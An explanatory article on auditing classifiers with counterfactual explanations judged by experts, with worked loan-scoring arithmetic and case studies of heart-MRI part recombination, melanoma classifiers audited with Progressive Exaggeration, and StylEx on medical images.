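# Auditing AI models with counterfactual explanations judged by domain experts

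## What a counterfactual explanation tells an auditor

A counterfactual explanation explains an AI model's output by showing a changed version of the input that makes the model give a different output. For a refused loan, it might be the same application with a higher income. For a photograph of a mole that a classifier labels malignant, it might be the same photograph with paler pigment, which the classifier labels benign. Neither explanation requires reading the model's internal parameters, which number in the millions in a modern image classifier.

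Auditors use counterfactual explanations to find out which features of an input a model, called the *audited model*, relies on. A second model or an algorithm, the *generator*, produces changed versions of an original input, the *reference case*. Domain experts such as dermatologists or radiologists compare many changed inputs with their originals and name the attributes that differ. An *attribute* is a property that an expert can name and see differ between two inputs, such as darker pigmentation. The experts also judge whether each change could occur in a real patient and whether it should affect the decision. Most published audits of this kind concern medical images, and their results may not carry over to other data. The arithmetic is simpler in lending, because the inputs are a few named numbers.

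### The search for the nearest changed input

The standard definition comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who turned an idea from philosophy into a calculation. The philosopher David Lewis had analysed statements of the form "if S were the case, Q would be the case" by asking what holds in the closest possible world in which S is true. Wachter and colleagues put inputs to a model in the place of possible worlds, and a numerical distance in the place of closeness. Their counterfactual x′ solves

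min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this expression, x is the reference case, x′ is a candidate for the changed version, and y′ is the target output. The function f is the audited model with its trained weights fixed, so f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate. The squared term measures how far that output is from the target, and d(x, x′) measures how far the candidate is from the reference case. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. Maximising over λ rules out any candidate that misses the target, since a larger λ can make the penalty for even a small gap arbitrarily large. In practice, the search solves for x′ at one value of λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. The search can stop at a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the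 best result.

The distance they suggested as a first choice adds up the changes in all features, after dividing each by how much that feature normally varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here k runs over the features, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. It is the median distance of all cases in the dataset from the feature's median. If the MAD of income is 20, half of all applicants have incomes within 20 of the median income.

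### A loan application

Suppose a lender computes a score of 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.03 × age − 2, and approves any application that scores 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000, two missed payments and an age of 30 scores 1.6 − 1.0 + 0.9 − 2 = −0.5, so the lender refuses. If nothing else changed, the score would reach 0 if the applicant's income rose by 0.5 / 0.04 = 12.5 thousand, to 52,500. It would also reach 0 with one fewer missed payment, which adds 0.5, or if the applicant were 0.5 / 0.03 ≈ 16.7 years older, at 46.7.

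All three changes reverse the decision. Which one is nearest depends on the units used to measure distance. The table gives the distance of each change in raw units and for two invented populations of applicants, whose MADs are listed in the order income, missed payments, age.

| Change to the application | Raw units | MADs of 20, 1 and 10 | MADs of 10, 1 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 52.5 | 12.5 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
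| Missed payments from 2 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age from 30 to 46.7 | 16.7 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

In raw units, the nearest counterfactual is the one that changes the number of missed payments. When each change is divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the nearest counterfactual is the higher income if incomes vary widely, and the higher age if ages vary widely. The lender's formula is the same in all three cases. If more than half of the applicants have no missed payments, the MAD of that feature is zero, so the division fails and someone has to pick a scale by hand.

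In the first of the two populations, the result also depends on λ. At λ = 1 the distance outweighs the gap, so the search leaves the application unchanged. At λ = 10 it raises the income to about 50.9, which gives a score of −0.06, and at λ = 100 to about 52.3. The income approaches 52.5 as λ grows.

The form of the distance matters as well as its units. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which is why Wachter and colleagues preferred it. Minimizing the sum of squared changes in raw units spreads the change over all the features. For this applicant, it gives an income of 40.08, an age of 30.06 and 1.01 missed payments, although the number of missed payments must be a whole number.

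Wachter and colleagues found both effects in real data. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance test score and race, and asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With squared distances in raw units, and with race restricted to its two recorded values, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends near 4, and a test score of 20.6. After they rescaled each feature by its spread, the answer became 2.9 and 34.1. With the MAD distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and only the test score changed, to 34.9. An auditor would conclude from the first answer alone that the network depends chiefly on grades, but from the last alone that it depends on the test. Any audit should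 therefore record the distance used along with the findings.

### Five properties of a counterfactual

*Validity* means that the audited model gives the intended output for the counterfactual. For the applicant above, an income of 52.5 is valid, but an income of 50 is not, because the score is still −0.1.

*Proximity* measures how small the total change is, and *sparsity* measures how few features change. Changing income to 48 and age to 36 also brings the score to exactly 0, but it changes two features when one would be enough. Researchers have not settled how sparse an explanation should be. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 methods and found that few papers specify a number, and that those numbers range from one or two changed features to between eight and thirty. In the first direct user tests the review found, run by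 a group in Ulm, people rated explanations with two or three changes above those with one.

A counterfactual is *plausible* if it could occur in the world where people use the model. An applicant could easily have an income of 52.5 but could not have 1.01 missed payments, however close that is to the reference case. Keane and colleagues give the similar example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a two-room house but meaningless. A plausible counterfactual may still describe a change the applicant can't make. Many people have one missed payment, but this applicant cannot undo the second. Researchers disagree about how plausible counterfactuals need to be for an audit.

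*Faithfulness* means that the explanation shows what the audited model uses, rather than something added by the generator or another model. Consider a second lender whose formula ignores age: 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments − 1.1. The applicant again scores −0.5. Suppose the generator has learned from past applications that people with higher incomes are usually older, so it returns an income of 52.5 and an age of 38. The result is valid, since the second lender would approve it, and it is plausible, but it is unfaithful because a reader would infer that age affects the score. *Entanglement* is a generator's tendency to change several attributes together, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. It is far harder to notice in a photograph than in a row of three numbers.

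A validity check cannot detect this fault. As *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) points out, a valid counterfactual agrees with the model's prediction by construction, so that agreement is no evidence of quality. That paper defines faithfulness as consistency with what the model has learned about the data. An auditor asks the more specific question of whether each visible change contributed to the new output. The term "plausible" also has a different meaning in research on written explanations. There it describes an account that seems right, whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning, a definition that *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) credits to Jacovi and Goldberg.

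### What one counterfactual leaves open

Raising the applicant's income from 40 to 52.5 is one change that would lead to approval if everything else stayed the same. This does not show that the income of 40 was the reason for the refusal in any stronger sense, because an income of 30 would also have led to refusal, and a better payment record would have led to approval at 40. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) formally distinguish a *necessary reason*, which is a part of the input that changes the decision when altered to any other value, from a *sufficient reason*, which is a set of new values that produces a different decision. They derive five types of counterfactual from this distinction and show that nearly all existing methods produce a single type, which is sufficient and applies only to the input under examination.

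If the counterfactual is truly the nearest one, every input closer to the reference case must keep the original label (*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, 2022). In the first population of the table, no application within a distance of 0.625 of the applicant's would succeed, whatever combination of changes it contained. An auditor can test that by sampling applications inside the radius. A counterfactual that is only roughly nearest gives no such guarantee, and it may contain changes that had no effect on the decision. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes two altered loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and both receive the desired decision. A person who sees only the one in which gender changed will think gender was a cause, although the model would have approved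 the application without that change.

An auditor can just as easily conclude, wrongly, that a model ignores a protected feature. Wachter and colleagues used the MAD distance to generate counterfactuals for five students. For the two recorded in the dataset as black, the counterfactuals changed their race to white, among other changes. For the three recorded as white, only the test score changed. The first two results show that the network's predictions depended on race, but the other three, taken alone, would have suggested that the same network ignored it. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes a protected feature is evidence that the model depends on it, but one that leaves the feature unchanged is not evidence that the feature is irrelevant. The choice and number of reference cases therefore limit what an auditor can find.

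### Adversarial examples, causal counterfactuals and saliency maps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Finding one can use the same mathematics as finding a counterfactual explanation, and Wachter and colleagues called one common kind of adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name." Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for finding the two are equivalent. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), go further and treat the two as formally identical. In their view, the difference lies in the input, because people can interpret a change in income but not a change in the value of a single pixel.

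Freiesleben disagrees, and his argument is good. An adversarial example must be misclassified by definition, but a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that is right about every input therefore has no adversarial examples, though one can still find the nearest image of a 9 to a given image of a 3. Browne and Swift nevertheless identify the practical difficulty for the auditor of an image model. If the generator may alter any pixel, the nearest counterfactual often differs from the original only by a faint pattern that no radiologist can see. Such a counterfactual can be faithful, since the model did respond to the pattern, and still be useless to an expert who has to name what changed.

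A causal counterfactual is about the world rather than the model. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) summarises Judea Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge: association between variables, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened under conditions that nobody observed. Answers at the third level need a hypothesis about which variables influence which, but counterfactual explanations do not. Wachter and colleagues treat the features as independent and change them one by one or together, regardless of how they are related in the world. If a lender's model gave Capricorns a higher score, "had you been a Capricorn, you would have got the loan" would be a true statement about the model, even though star signs have no bearing on repayment. An auditor wants this sort of statement, but it would be a mistake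 to read it as a finding about borrowers or, in medicine, to read "paler pigment makes the classifier output benign" as a finding about cancer.

A saliency map, or heatmap, marks how relevant each pixel of an image was to the model's output, but it doesn't show which feature of the highlighted area mattered. If the map highlights a mole, the model may be responding to the mole's colour, border or size, or to a hair lying across it. Boge and Mosig note that critics have found heatmaps potentially misleading and ambiguous to interpret. A counterfactual that makes the mole paler but keeps its shape narrows the possibilities, provided that the generator changed nothing else.

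### Recourse and audit

Counterfactual explanations have two main uses, and a counterfactual that serves one can be useless for the other. *Recourse* means telling a person how to obtain a different decision. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, write that besides being valid and sparse, the advice must concern features the person can change and should respect the causal links between them. If the applicant above needs five years to reach a higher income, she will be 35, and an income of 48.75 will be enough. The advice also assumes that the lender will still use the same model when she applies again.

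European law gives this use some support. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to an automated decision, such as a credit score, can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It added that the referring Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a court may accept but need not require.

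An *audit* examines what the model relies on for everyone, not just for one applicant. Telling a 30-year-old woman that she would have been approved at age 46.7 is useless as advice, but it may be the most important thing an auditor learns about the lender. A generator built for recourse would miss other findings. Verma and colleagues ask that such a generator never change features like race or country of origin, but changing race exposed the law school network's dependence on it. An audit also needs many reference cases. Wachter and colleagues doubted that explanations of individual decisions were the right way to uncover systematic bias, and thought large-scale statistical analysis was more likely to succeed. Audits with experts partly address that doubt by collecting counterfactuals for many inputs and counting what recurs. To make the contrast easier to see, the auditor often makes a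 *counterfactual pair*, two changed versions of one reference case that push the audited model towards opposite outputs.

Counting which features change needs no expert in lending, because each feature is a named column. Images consist of unnamed pixels. A computer can report that thousands of them became lighter, but not whether the lesion lost pigment, the skin around it changed or the lamp was brighter. Dermatologists can tell, and did so in an audit of skin-lesion classifiers. Naming the change is the expert's first contribution, so the audit will not record a model's dependence on anything that no expert can see or describe.

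The expert then judges whether the named attribute is a sound reason for the decision. Boge and Mosig describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise data from the X-ray device in an emergency room, where pneumonia was more common than elsewhere. Such a feature is a *shortcut*. It predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for the decision, and it fails in a hospital with different equipment. A counterfactual can show that the classifier's output changes with the trace of a device, but the expert needs knowledge of radiology to recognise that the trace has nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

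## Choosing which features may change

Before generating any counterfactuals, an auditor decides which features the generator may change and by how much. For data in tables, the auditor only has to set these limits, but images also require a vocabulary of nameable things in the image that can change, because pixels have no names. The limits and the vocabulary both restrict the findings, because if the generator may not change a feature, no counterfactual will show directly that the audited model uses it.

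### Stating a limit and applying it

In tabular data, a feature is *immutable* if the person it describes can't change it and *actionable* if they can. It is *monotonic* if it can change in only one direction, as age does. *Causally linked* features change together, so someone who gains five years of experience also ages five years. The table shows how an expert can state each limit.

| Kind of feature | What the expert specifies | What the search does |
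|---|---|---|
| Immutable, such as country of birth | A mask over the column | Keeps the original value |
| Actionable, such as income | A lowest and a highest value | Tries only values in that range |
| Monotonic, such as age | The permitted direction | Uses the person's own value as a bound |
| Causally linked, such as age and experience | An arrow from one feature to the other | Rejects or penalises combinations that break the link |

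A hard constraint rules out any candidate that breaks it. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the quantity the search minimises, so the search can still choose a candidate that breaks it if the candidate is good enough in other respects.

Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, combine all these limits in a method called DANCE. Of the 13 earlier methods they compare, eight accept no constraints from experts, and three accept only permitted ranges. DANCE looks for the candidate with the smallest value of

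L = max[0, max over c ≠ d of (P_c − P_d)] + λ · (ω₁L_div + ω₂L_prox + ω₃L_spars + ω₄L_plaus)

P_d and P_c are the probabilities that the audited model gives to the desired class d and to another class c. The first term is zero when the desired class is at least as probable as any other. The remaining terms penalise counterfactuals that resemble those already found, lie far from the reference case, change many features or break the links between features. The weights ω are all 1 by default.

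Experts state the links as a graph, in which an arrow runs from one feature to another that depends on it. They may draw only part of the graph and let an algorithm learn the rest from data. If a learned arrow contradicts an expert's, the program deletes the learned one. In the simpler of two versions, each arrow has a weight, and the program predicts every feature from the features that point to it. The penalty is the average squared gap between the candidate's values and these predictions:

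L_plaus = (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ′ − vᵢ)²,  where vᵢ = Σₚ wₚᵢ · xₚ′

Here n is the number of features, xᵢ′ is the candidate's value for feature i, and wₚᵢ is the weight of the arrow from feature p to feature i. Suppose three features are each scaled to have an average of zero, and the arrow from experience to income has a weight of 0.5. A candidate with an experience of 1 and an income of 0.5 fits this link exactly. An income of 2 would add (2 − 0.5)² / 3 = 0.75 to the penalty. The other version replaces the weights with tables of probabilities, which can express forbidden combinations such as a pregnant man.

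The search starts from real cases, including some the model already puts in the desired class, and from artificial cases sampled from the graph. It then proposes changes within the permitted ranges and discards any candidate that breaks a hard constraint. It uses only the model's output probabilities, so an auditor without access to the model's internals could run it.

Bobek and colleagues tested DANCE on 140 public datasets. They could not ask experts to draw that many graphs, so they learned all of them from the data. With the link penalty on, the counterfactuals scored about 20% better on plausibility, which is unsurprising because plausibility was measured with the same penalty. The counterfactuals also changed more features, since changing one feature forced changes in those that depend on it, and this is a drawback in an audit. Bobek and colleagues warn that a wrong arrow in the graph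 can make the search reject realistic cases or accept unrealistic ones, and they recommend that experts review the graph when the stakes are high.

### Recourse freezes what an audit needs to vary

A recourse tool would freeze the loan applicant's age, because she cannot change it. In the population with MADs of 10, 1 and 20, her nearest counterfactual is an age of 46.7, at a distance of 0.83. With age frozen, it is one fewer missed payment, at a distance of 1. If an expert adds that nobody can undo a missed payment, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 52,500, at a distance of 1.25. All three counterfactuals are valid, but only the first changes her age.

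Freezing age also makes this lender look the same as the second lender, whose formula ignores age. Any 30-year-old gets the same score from both formulas, and so gets the same counterfactuals when age is frozen. An auditor could still find the difference by comparing applicants of different ages. A 20-year-old with the same income and payment record would need an income of 60,000 at the first lender and 52,500 at the second. Letting age vary would reveal the difference much more easily.

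In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) make the same point with a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mainly because of age. One true counterfactual is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger. Another is that the bank would have approved it if the applicant had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more. The second gives the applicant something to do, but it leaves out the main reason for the refusal and shifts responsibility from the bank to the applicant. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations meant to convey understanding may include impossible changes, provided the model was free to learn from such combinations. If the developers prevented that, the search for counterfactuals should respect the same limits.

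Research on recourse takes the opposite view of the same counterfactual. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as impractical and unfair if members of some group would have to change their age to follow it. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) notes, by contrast, that a classifier's discrimination could have been discovered if gender, or words related to it, had appeared often in its counterfactuals. The hiring audit in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) nearly reverses the limits that recourse places on which features may change. It separates legitimate qualifications from proxies for a protected characteristic, and changes the proxies.

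Readers could easily mistake the recourse results in a case study of DANCE for an audit. Bobek and colleagues worked with an email marketing company whose classifier predicted which campaigns would perform badly. Marketing experts drew a graph linking features such as the sending hour and the use of emojis in the subject line. The team allowed changes only to what recipients notice before opening a message, and kept the topic, links and images fixed. The search found a successful change for 3,248 (65%) of 5,000 campaigns that the classifier had rated as bad. The sending hour changed most often, 4,455 times across all the counterfactuals.

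A marketer can use that result, but an auditor could not infer from it that the classifier relies mainly on the sending hour, because the search never tried a different number of images. For the other 1,752 campaigns, the fixed features may have decided the outcome, or the search may have missed a change that would have worked.

Monotonic limits, which let a feature change in only one direction, can also hide how a model behaves. A lender's model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five or more. If the search may only increase the length of employment, it will never find that an applicant with six years would have been approved with three.

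Causal links between features are harder to decide about. Fairness audits usually change a sensitive attribute and hold all else equal, as *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes. But race is related to where people live and study. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with a Black student called Jamal and his white counterpart, Greg. Greg might have a grade average of 3.7 at the same high school, a 3.9 there to reflect the gap between the school's Black and white students, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. Each version of Greg gives a different test of whether Jamal was treated fairly, and experts would have to agree on which effects of race are fair before they could choose one.

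An auditor who only wants to know whether the model uses race as an input can change race and hold every other feature fixed. If the auditor also changes features linked to race, the result depends on both the model and a theory of society, and the auditor should state whose theory it is.

### Value judgements in features and scales

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that seemingly technical settings contain judgements about people's lives. An explanation that names a few features omits the rest, so someone has to decide which ones matter. That choice often depends on the scale used to compare changes in different features. Scales taken from the training data, such as the median absolute deviation (MAD), set arbitrary exchange rates between features. An extra year of employment might count as much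 as $5,000 of income on a scale from one lender's data, and as much as $10,000 on a scale from a competitor's.

Neither rate reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant. Barocas and colleagues think it would be more sensible to scale advice by the money, time or effort a change takes. But these differ from person to person, and a lender could estimate them only by prying into people's health and family lives. A scale that favours easy changes can also hide the fact that a decision depended mostly on race, and lead the applicant to believe that they controlled the outcome. The lender makes all these choices and can make them in its own interest.

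An auditor can avoid part of the problem, because the auditor doesn't need to know how hard a change would be for anyone to make. For each feature separately, the auditor can report the smallest change that reverses the decision, as in the three changes calculated earlier for the loan applicant. Each change is reported in the feature's own units, so there is no need to convert between them. However, this method misses features that affect the output only in combination.

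US credit law suggests another check, because it requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Official guidance describes two ways to find those reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed. Suppose people who just pass at the first lender have an average income of 35,000, 1.8 missed payments and an age of 50. On average, they get 1.4 points for income, −0.9 for missed payments and 1.5 for age. The applicant gets 1.6, −1.0 and 0.9, so her largest shortfall by far is in age. The comparison therefore identifies age as the main reason, whether or not she could change it. The comparison is simple here because the lender adds up separate points for each feature, which many models do not do.

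Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that a complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, and that a company could search them for one that hides bias. They call this explanation hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until it gives a statistically significant result. An auditor who adjusts the limits after seeing the first counterfactuals runs the same risk. Auditors can reduce this risk by writing down the features, limits and scales before the search starts, and reporting any later change.

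Barocas and colleagues say that decision makers should at least disclose how they generate explanations. An audit report can list each frozen feature, who decided to freeze it and why. It can also give results under several scales, with and without the experts' constraints. If a feature appears in the results under every reasonable setting, the finding does not depend on one person's choice. Wachter and colleagues thought that several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than just the nearest one.

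### Where the vocabulary for images comes from

Clinicians already have vocabularies for describing some images, such as the seven-point checklist that dermatologists use to assess a mole. Each item has an agreed meaning, so an auditor can compare and count the answers of different experts. But these lists are meant for diagnosing disease, so they have no entry for a ruler beside the mole, the colour of the lamp or the mark of a particular scanner, which are the kinds of shortcut an audit should find.

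Experts who describe the changed images freely can write down any difference they see, including ones that nobody expected. They may still overlook a faint change, or leave out one that seems medically irrelevant. Their wording also varies, so someone has to decide whether "darker" and "more pigmented" describe the same attribute.

An algorithm can propose features that no expert would have thought of. StylEx, for example, searches a generator's internal settings for those that most affect the audited model's output. The settings have no names, and one of them may change several attributes at once, so an expert still has to interpret the result. The algorithm will also miss any feature that the generator cannot produce. If an image is divided into regions automatically, an expert has to interpret those too, because they may not match any part of the anatomy.

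Because these sources have different weaknesses, an auditor can reasonably use more than one. For instance, experts could describe the changes that an algorithm finds in their own words, then match their descriptions to a checklist where possible. Any change that doesn't match the checklist deserves attention, because it may be a shortcut.

### Replacing parts of the heart

In *MiMICRI*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) let medical experts choose from a fixed vocabulary. The researchers audited a neural network they had trained to predict hypertension, or high blood pressure, from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) videos of the beating heart. The data came from 23,043 people in the UK Biobank, a large research database. The network's accuracy was 0.87, but its area under the curve was only 0.65, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen person with hypertension above one without it about 65%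 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The vocabulary had three entries: the cavity of the left ventricle, the muscle around it, and the cavity of the right ventricle. A segmentation program trained on experts' labels marked these parts in every scan. The user picks a target scan and the parts to replace, then chooses source scans for which the network gave the opposite prediction, optionally filtering them by age and other patient data. The software removes the chosen parts from the target, lines up the centres and copies in the corresponding pixels from the source. Recombined scans that change the network's prediction count as counterfactuals.

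For a demonstration, Guo and colleagues took 100 scans. The network had classified 21 as hypertension and 79 as normal. The researchers combined each scan in one group with each scan in the other, in both directions and with all seven possible selections of parts. This produced 23,226 recombined scans, or 3,318 for each selection.

| Parts replaced | Share of scans that changed the prediction |
|---|---|
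| Left cavity | 15.7% |
| Left muscle | 0% |
| Right cavity | 14.9% |
| Left cavity and left muscle | 19.3% |
| Left muscle and right cavity | 23.0% |
| Both cavities | 14.2% |
| All three | 23.6% |

The zero is surprising, because a thickened left ventricular muscle is one of the first things clinicians look for in severe hypertension. The network may still use the muscle, since replacing it along with the right cavity changed the prediction more often than replacing the right cavity alone. Guo and colleagues attribute the zero to anatomy, because the muscle encloses the left cavity and neither can change shape without the other. They report no experiment that would rule out other causes, such as a fault in the copying. They also took every source from the group with the opposite prediction, so the percentages don't show how often pasting in a part from a source with the same prediction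 would have changed the output.

Two experts assessed the method in three online meetings of about an hour each. One was a paediatric cardiologist with nine years of experience, and the other was a data scientist who had recently moved to heart imaging after eight years in brain imaging. Both found the recombined scans easier to interpret than existing tools such as heatmaps. The data scientist liked that even the scans that left the prediction unchanged were informative. The cardiologist wanted to compare only patients with similar clinical characteristics, so that differences in those characteristics would not drive the predictions. The data scientist thought this might be unnecessary when developing a model that isn't given that information.

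The cardiologist also pointed out that the three parts a user could select did not include body fat, which is associated with hypertension and is visible in the scans. If the network were using only fat in the abdomen or chest wall, he said, it probably wouldn't matter which part of the heart one replaced.

The cardiologist's main complaint was that some of the scans were anatomically impossible. One had a double wall in the right ventricle, and another had disordered structures. "You can manipulate the image but that's not what a real person looks like," he said. Guo and colleagues had already checked a random set of recombined scans with the segmentation program, but it identified the parts well and so did not reveal the problem. The cardiologist objected to how the software combined the parts, not to the underlying idea. Making the scans more realistic would require changing the tissue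 around the replaced part, and an auditor could then no longer attribute a new prediction to that part alone.

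## Generating counterfactuals for experts to read

The anatomically impossible hearts came from pasting parts of real scans together. A neural network trained on real images can avoid such joins because it learns to draw the whole image. But because it redraws everything, it can also change features that do not affect the audited model's output. An auditor therefore needs to know what caused each change, as well as whether the result looks real.

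Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, StylEx and classifier-guided diffusion all produce such images using the audited model's *gradient*. For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the output would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Computing it normally requires a copy of the model with its weights. An auditor with only *query access* can submit images and read the outputs, but cannot compute the gradient directly.

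### Progressive Exaggeration: redrawing the whole image

Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration trains a generator to alter images so that a particular model's output changes. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) modified this method to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. The generator takes a photograph and a target for the classifier's output, chosen from ten equal bins that cover the range from 0 to 1 and are numbered 0 to 9. Given bin 8, it should return a version of the photograph that the classifier scores at about 0.85, the centre of that bin.

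The generator is part of a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. One of them, the *discriminator*, learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misjudges. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 1 · L_realism + 1 · L_classifier + 3 · L_cycle

The realism loss is high when the discriminator classifies the image as generated. The classifier loss is high when the audited classifier's output for the image is far from the centre of the requested bin. The cycle loss tests whether the change can be undone. If the classifier scores the original photograph at 0.15, which is in bin 1, the generator might produce a version for bin 8 and then turn that version back into one for bin 1. The cycle loss measures how far this last image is from the original, so it penalises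 a generator that swaps the mole for a different one, because the original could not be recovered.

The weight of the cycle loss affects how large the changes are. DeGrave and colleagues gradually lowered it from 100, the value suggested in the original publication, to 3. They chose the weight by eye, looking for counterfactuals that differed visibly from the original photographs but still resembled them. The size of a change therefore depends partly on the auditor's settings and does not directly measure the classifier's sensitivity. The team used the same settings for every generator so that they could compare the classifiers.

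Their most important modification was to the discriminator. In the original method, the discriminator also receives the requested bin and compares the generated image only with real images whose outputs fall in that bin. This can introduce changes that the classifier does not respond to. For example, most photographs with scores above 0.8 might include a ruler, because doctors measure suspicious moles, even though the classifier's output does not depend on rulers. A generated image for bin 8 without a ruler would be easy to recognise as fake, so the generator would learn to add one. A dermatologist would see a ruler appear whenever the score rose and wrongly conclude that the classifier uses rulers.

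DeGrave and colleagues removed the bin from the discriminator's inputs, so it compares generated images with real images of every score. Many of those real images have no ruler, so a missing ruler no longer suggests that an image is fake, and adding one improves neither the realism loss nor the classifier loss. This removes one cause of irrelevant changes, but the generator may still entangle attributes. For instance, DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether darker background skin in their counterfactuals represented skin tone or lighting.

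The team also made two counterfactuals from each photograph, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Comparing these two versions is safer than comparing either with the original. If the generator slightly smooths the skin in every image, both versions will have smooth skin, and the dermatologists will not record smoothness as a difference. The team discarded counterfactuals that fell on the wrong side of the classifier's decision threshold or had visible artefacts, such as marks resembling water droplets. When they retrained a generator from scratch, the same attributes varied between the benign and malignant versions, so those differences were not an accident of a single training run.

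Getting gradients took a lot of work. Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps, so the team unpacked the Android installation files, extracted the networks and rebuilt them in software that can compute gradients. One app stored its numbers at reduced precision, which the team simulated in a way that kept the gradients useful. On 1,000 test images, the rebuilt network's outputs correlated at 0.99 with the original's. A third classifier, ModelDerm, adjusts the contrast of each image with a procedure that the team could only approximate, and the correlation for it was 0.96. ModelDerm's developers shared only a version from 2018. The developers of some other classifiers declined to share their weights, so the team could not audit those models.

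DeGrave and colleagues audited a smaller replica of the fifth classifier because the original took so much computation. The original, which won a 2020 melanoma competition, combined 90 networks and applied each to eight flips and rotations of the image, so a single prediction took 720 evaluations. The replica they trained had three networks, and its area under the curve in cross-validation was 0.966, compared with 0.985 for the original. They suspected that the two models make predictions in similar ways, but did not present their audit as a definitive account of the original.

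Even with that saving, training one generator took between a week and a month on a single graphics card. The team needed ten generators, one for each of the five classifiers on each of two image collections, or between ten weeks and ten months of computing in total. One collection had only 889 suitable photographs, and training went through them about 10,000 times.

### StylEx: changing one attribute at a time

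A counterfactual from Progressive Exaggeration may have darker pigment, a rougher border and a different colour balance at once. StylEx, introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), tries to show each attribute separately. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye.

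StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator controlled by a long list of numbers called *style coordinates*. Changing one coordinate often changes one recognisable property of the image. However, ordinary StyleGAN2 training doesn't involve a classifier, so the generator might produce realistic retinas that lack the faint sign a classifier uses.

Lang and colleagues therefore made three changes to the training. They added an encoder, which converts a real image into the generator's inputs so that the generator can redraw it, and a loss that penalises differences between the two images. They also gave the generator the audited model's output for the original image as an extra input. Finally, they penalised any redrawn image that the audited model treats differently from the original. *Explaining in Style* defines this classifier loss as

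L_cls = D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)]

where C(x) is the audited model's output for the original, C(x′) is its output for the redrawn image, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original scores 0.90 and the redrawn image 0.85, the loss is about 0.01. If the redrawn image scores 0.60, the loss is about 0.31. Lang and colleagues also penalised differences between the activations that the two images produce inside the audited model.

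After training, a search finds the coordinates that affect the audited model's output. For each image, the software moves each coordinate in turn up and down by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, redraws the image, and records how much the output changes. Over many images from each class, it counts how often each coordinate changes the output by more than 0.15. Experts then see the highest-ranked attributes one by one, each increased and decreased in a set of example images. Lang and colleagues showed them to a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers.

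A change in score can meet the 0.15 threshold without changing the label. For example, an X-ray whose score rises from 0.30 to 0.46 counts, even though its label would stay the same with a cut-off of 0.5. StylEx therefore shows what moves the output, which may not be the smallest change that reverses the label. The threshold can also exclude weak attributes that would reverse the label together, such as three that each add 0.1 to the score.

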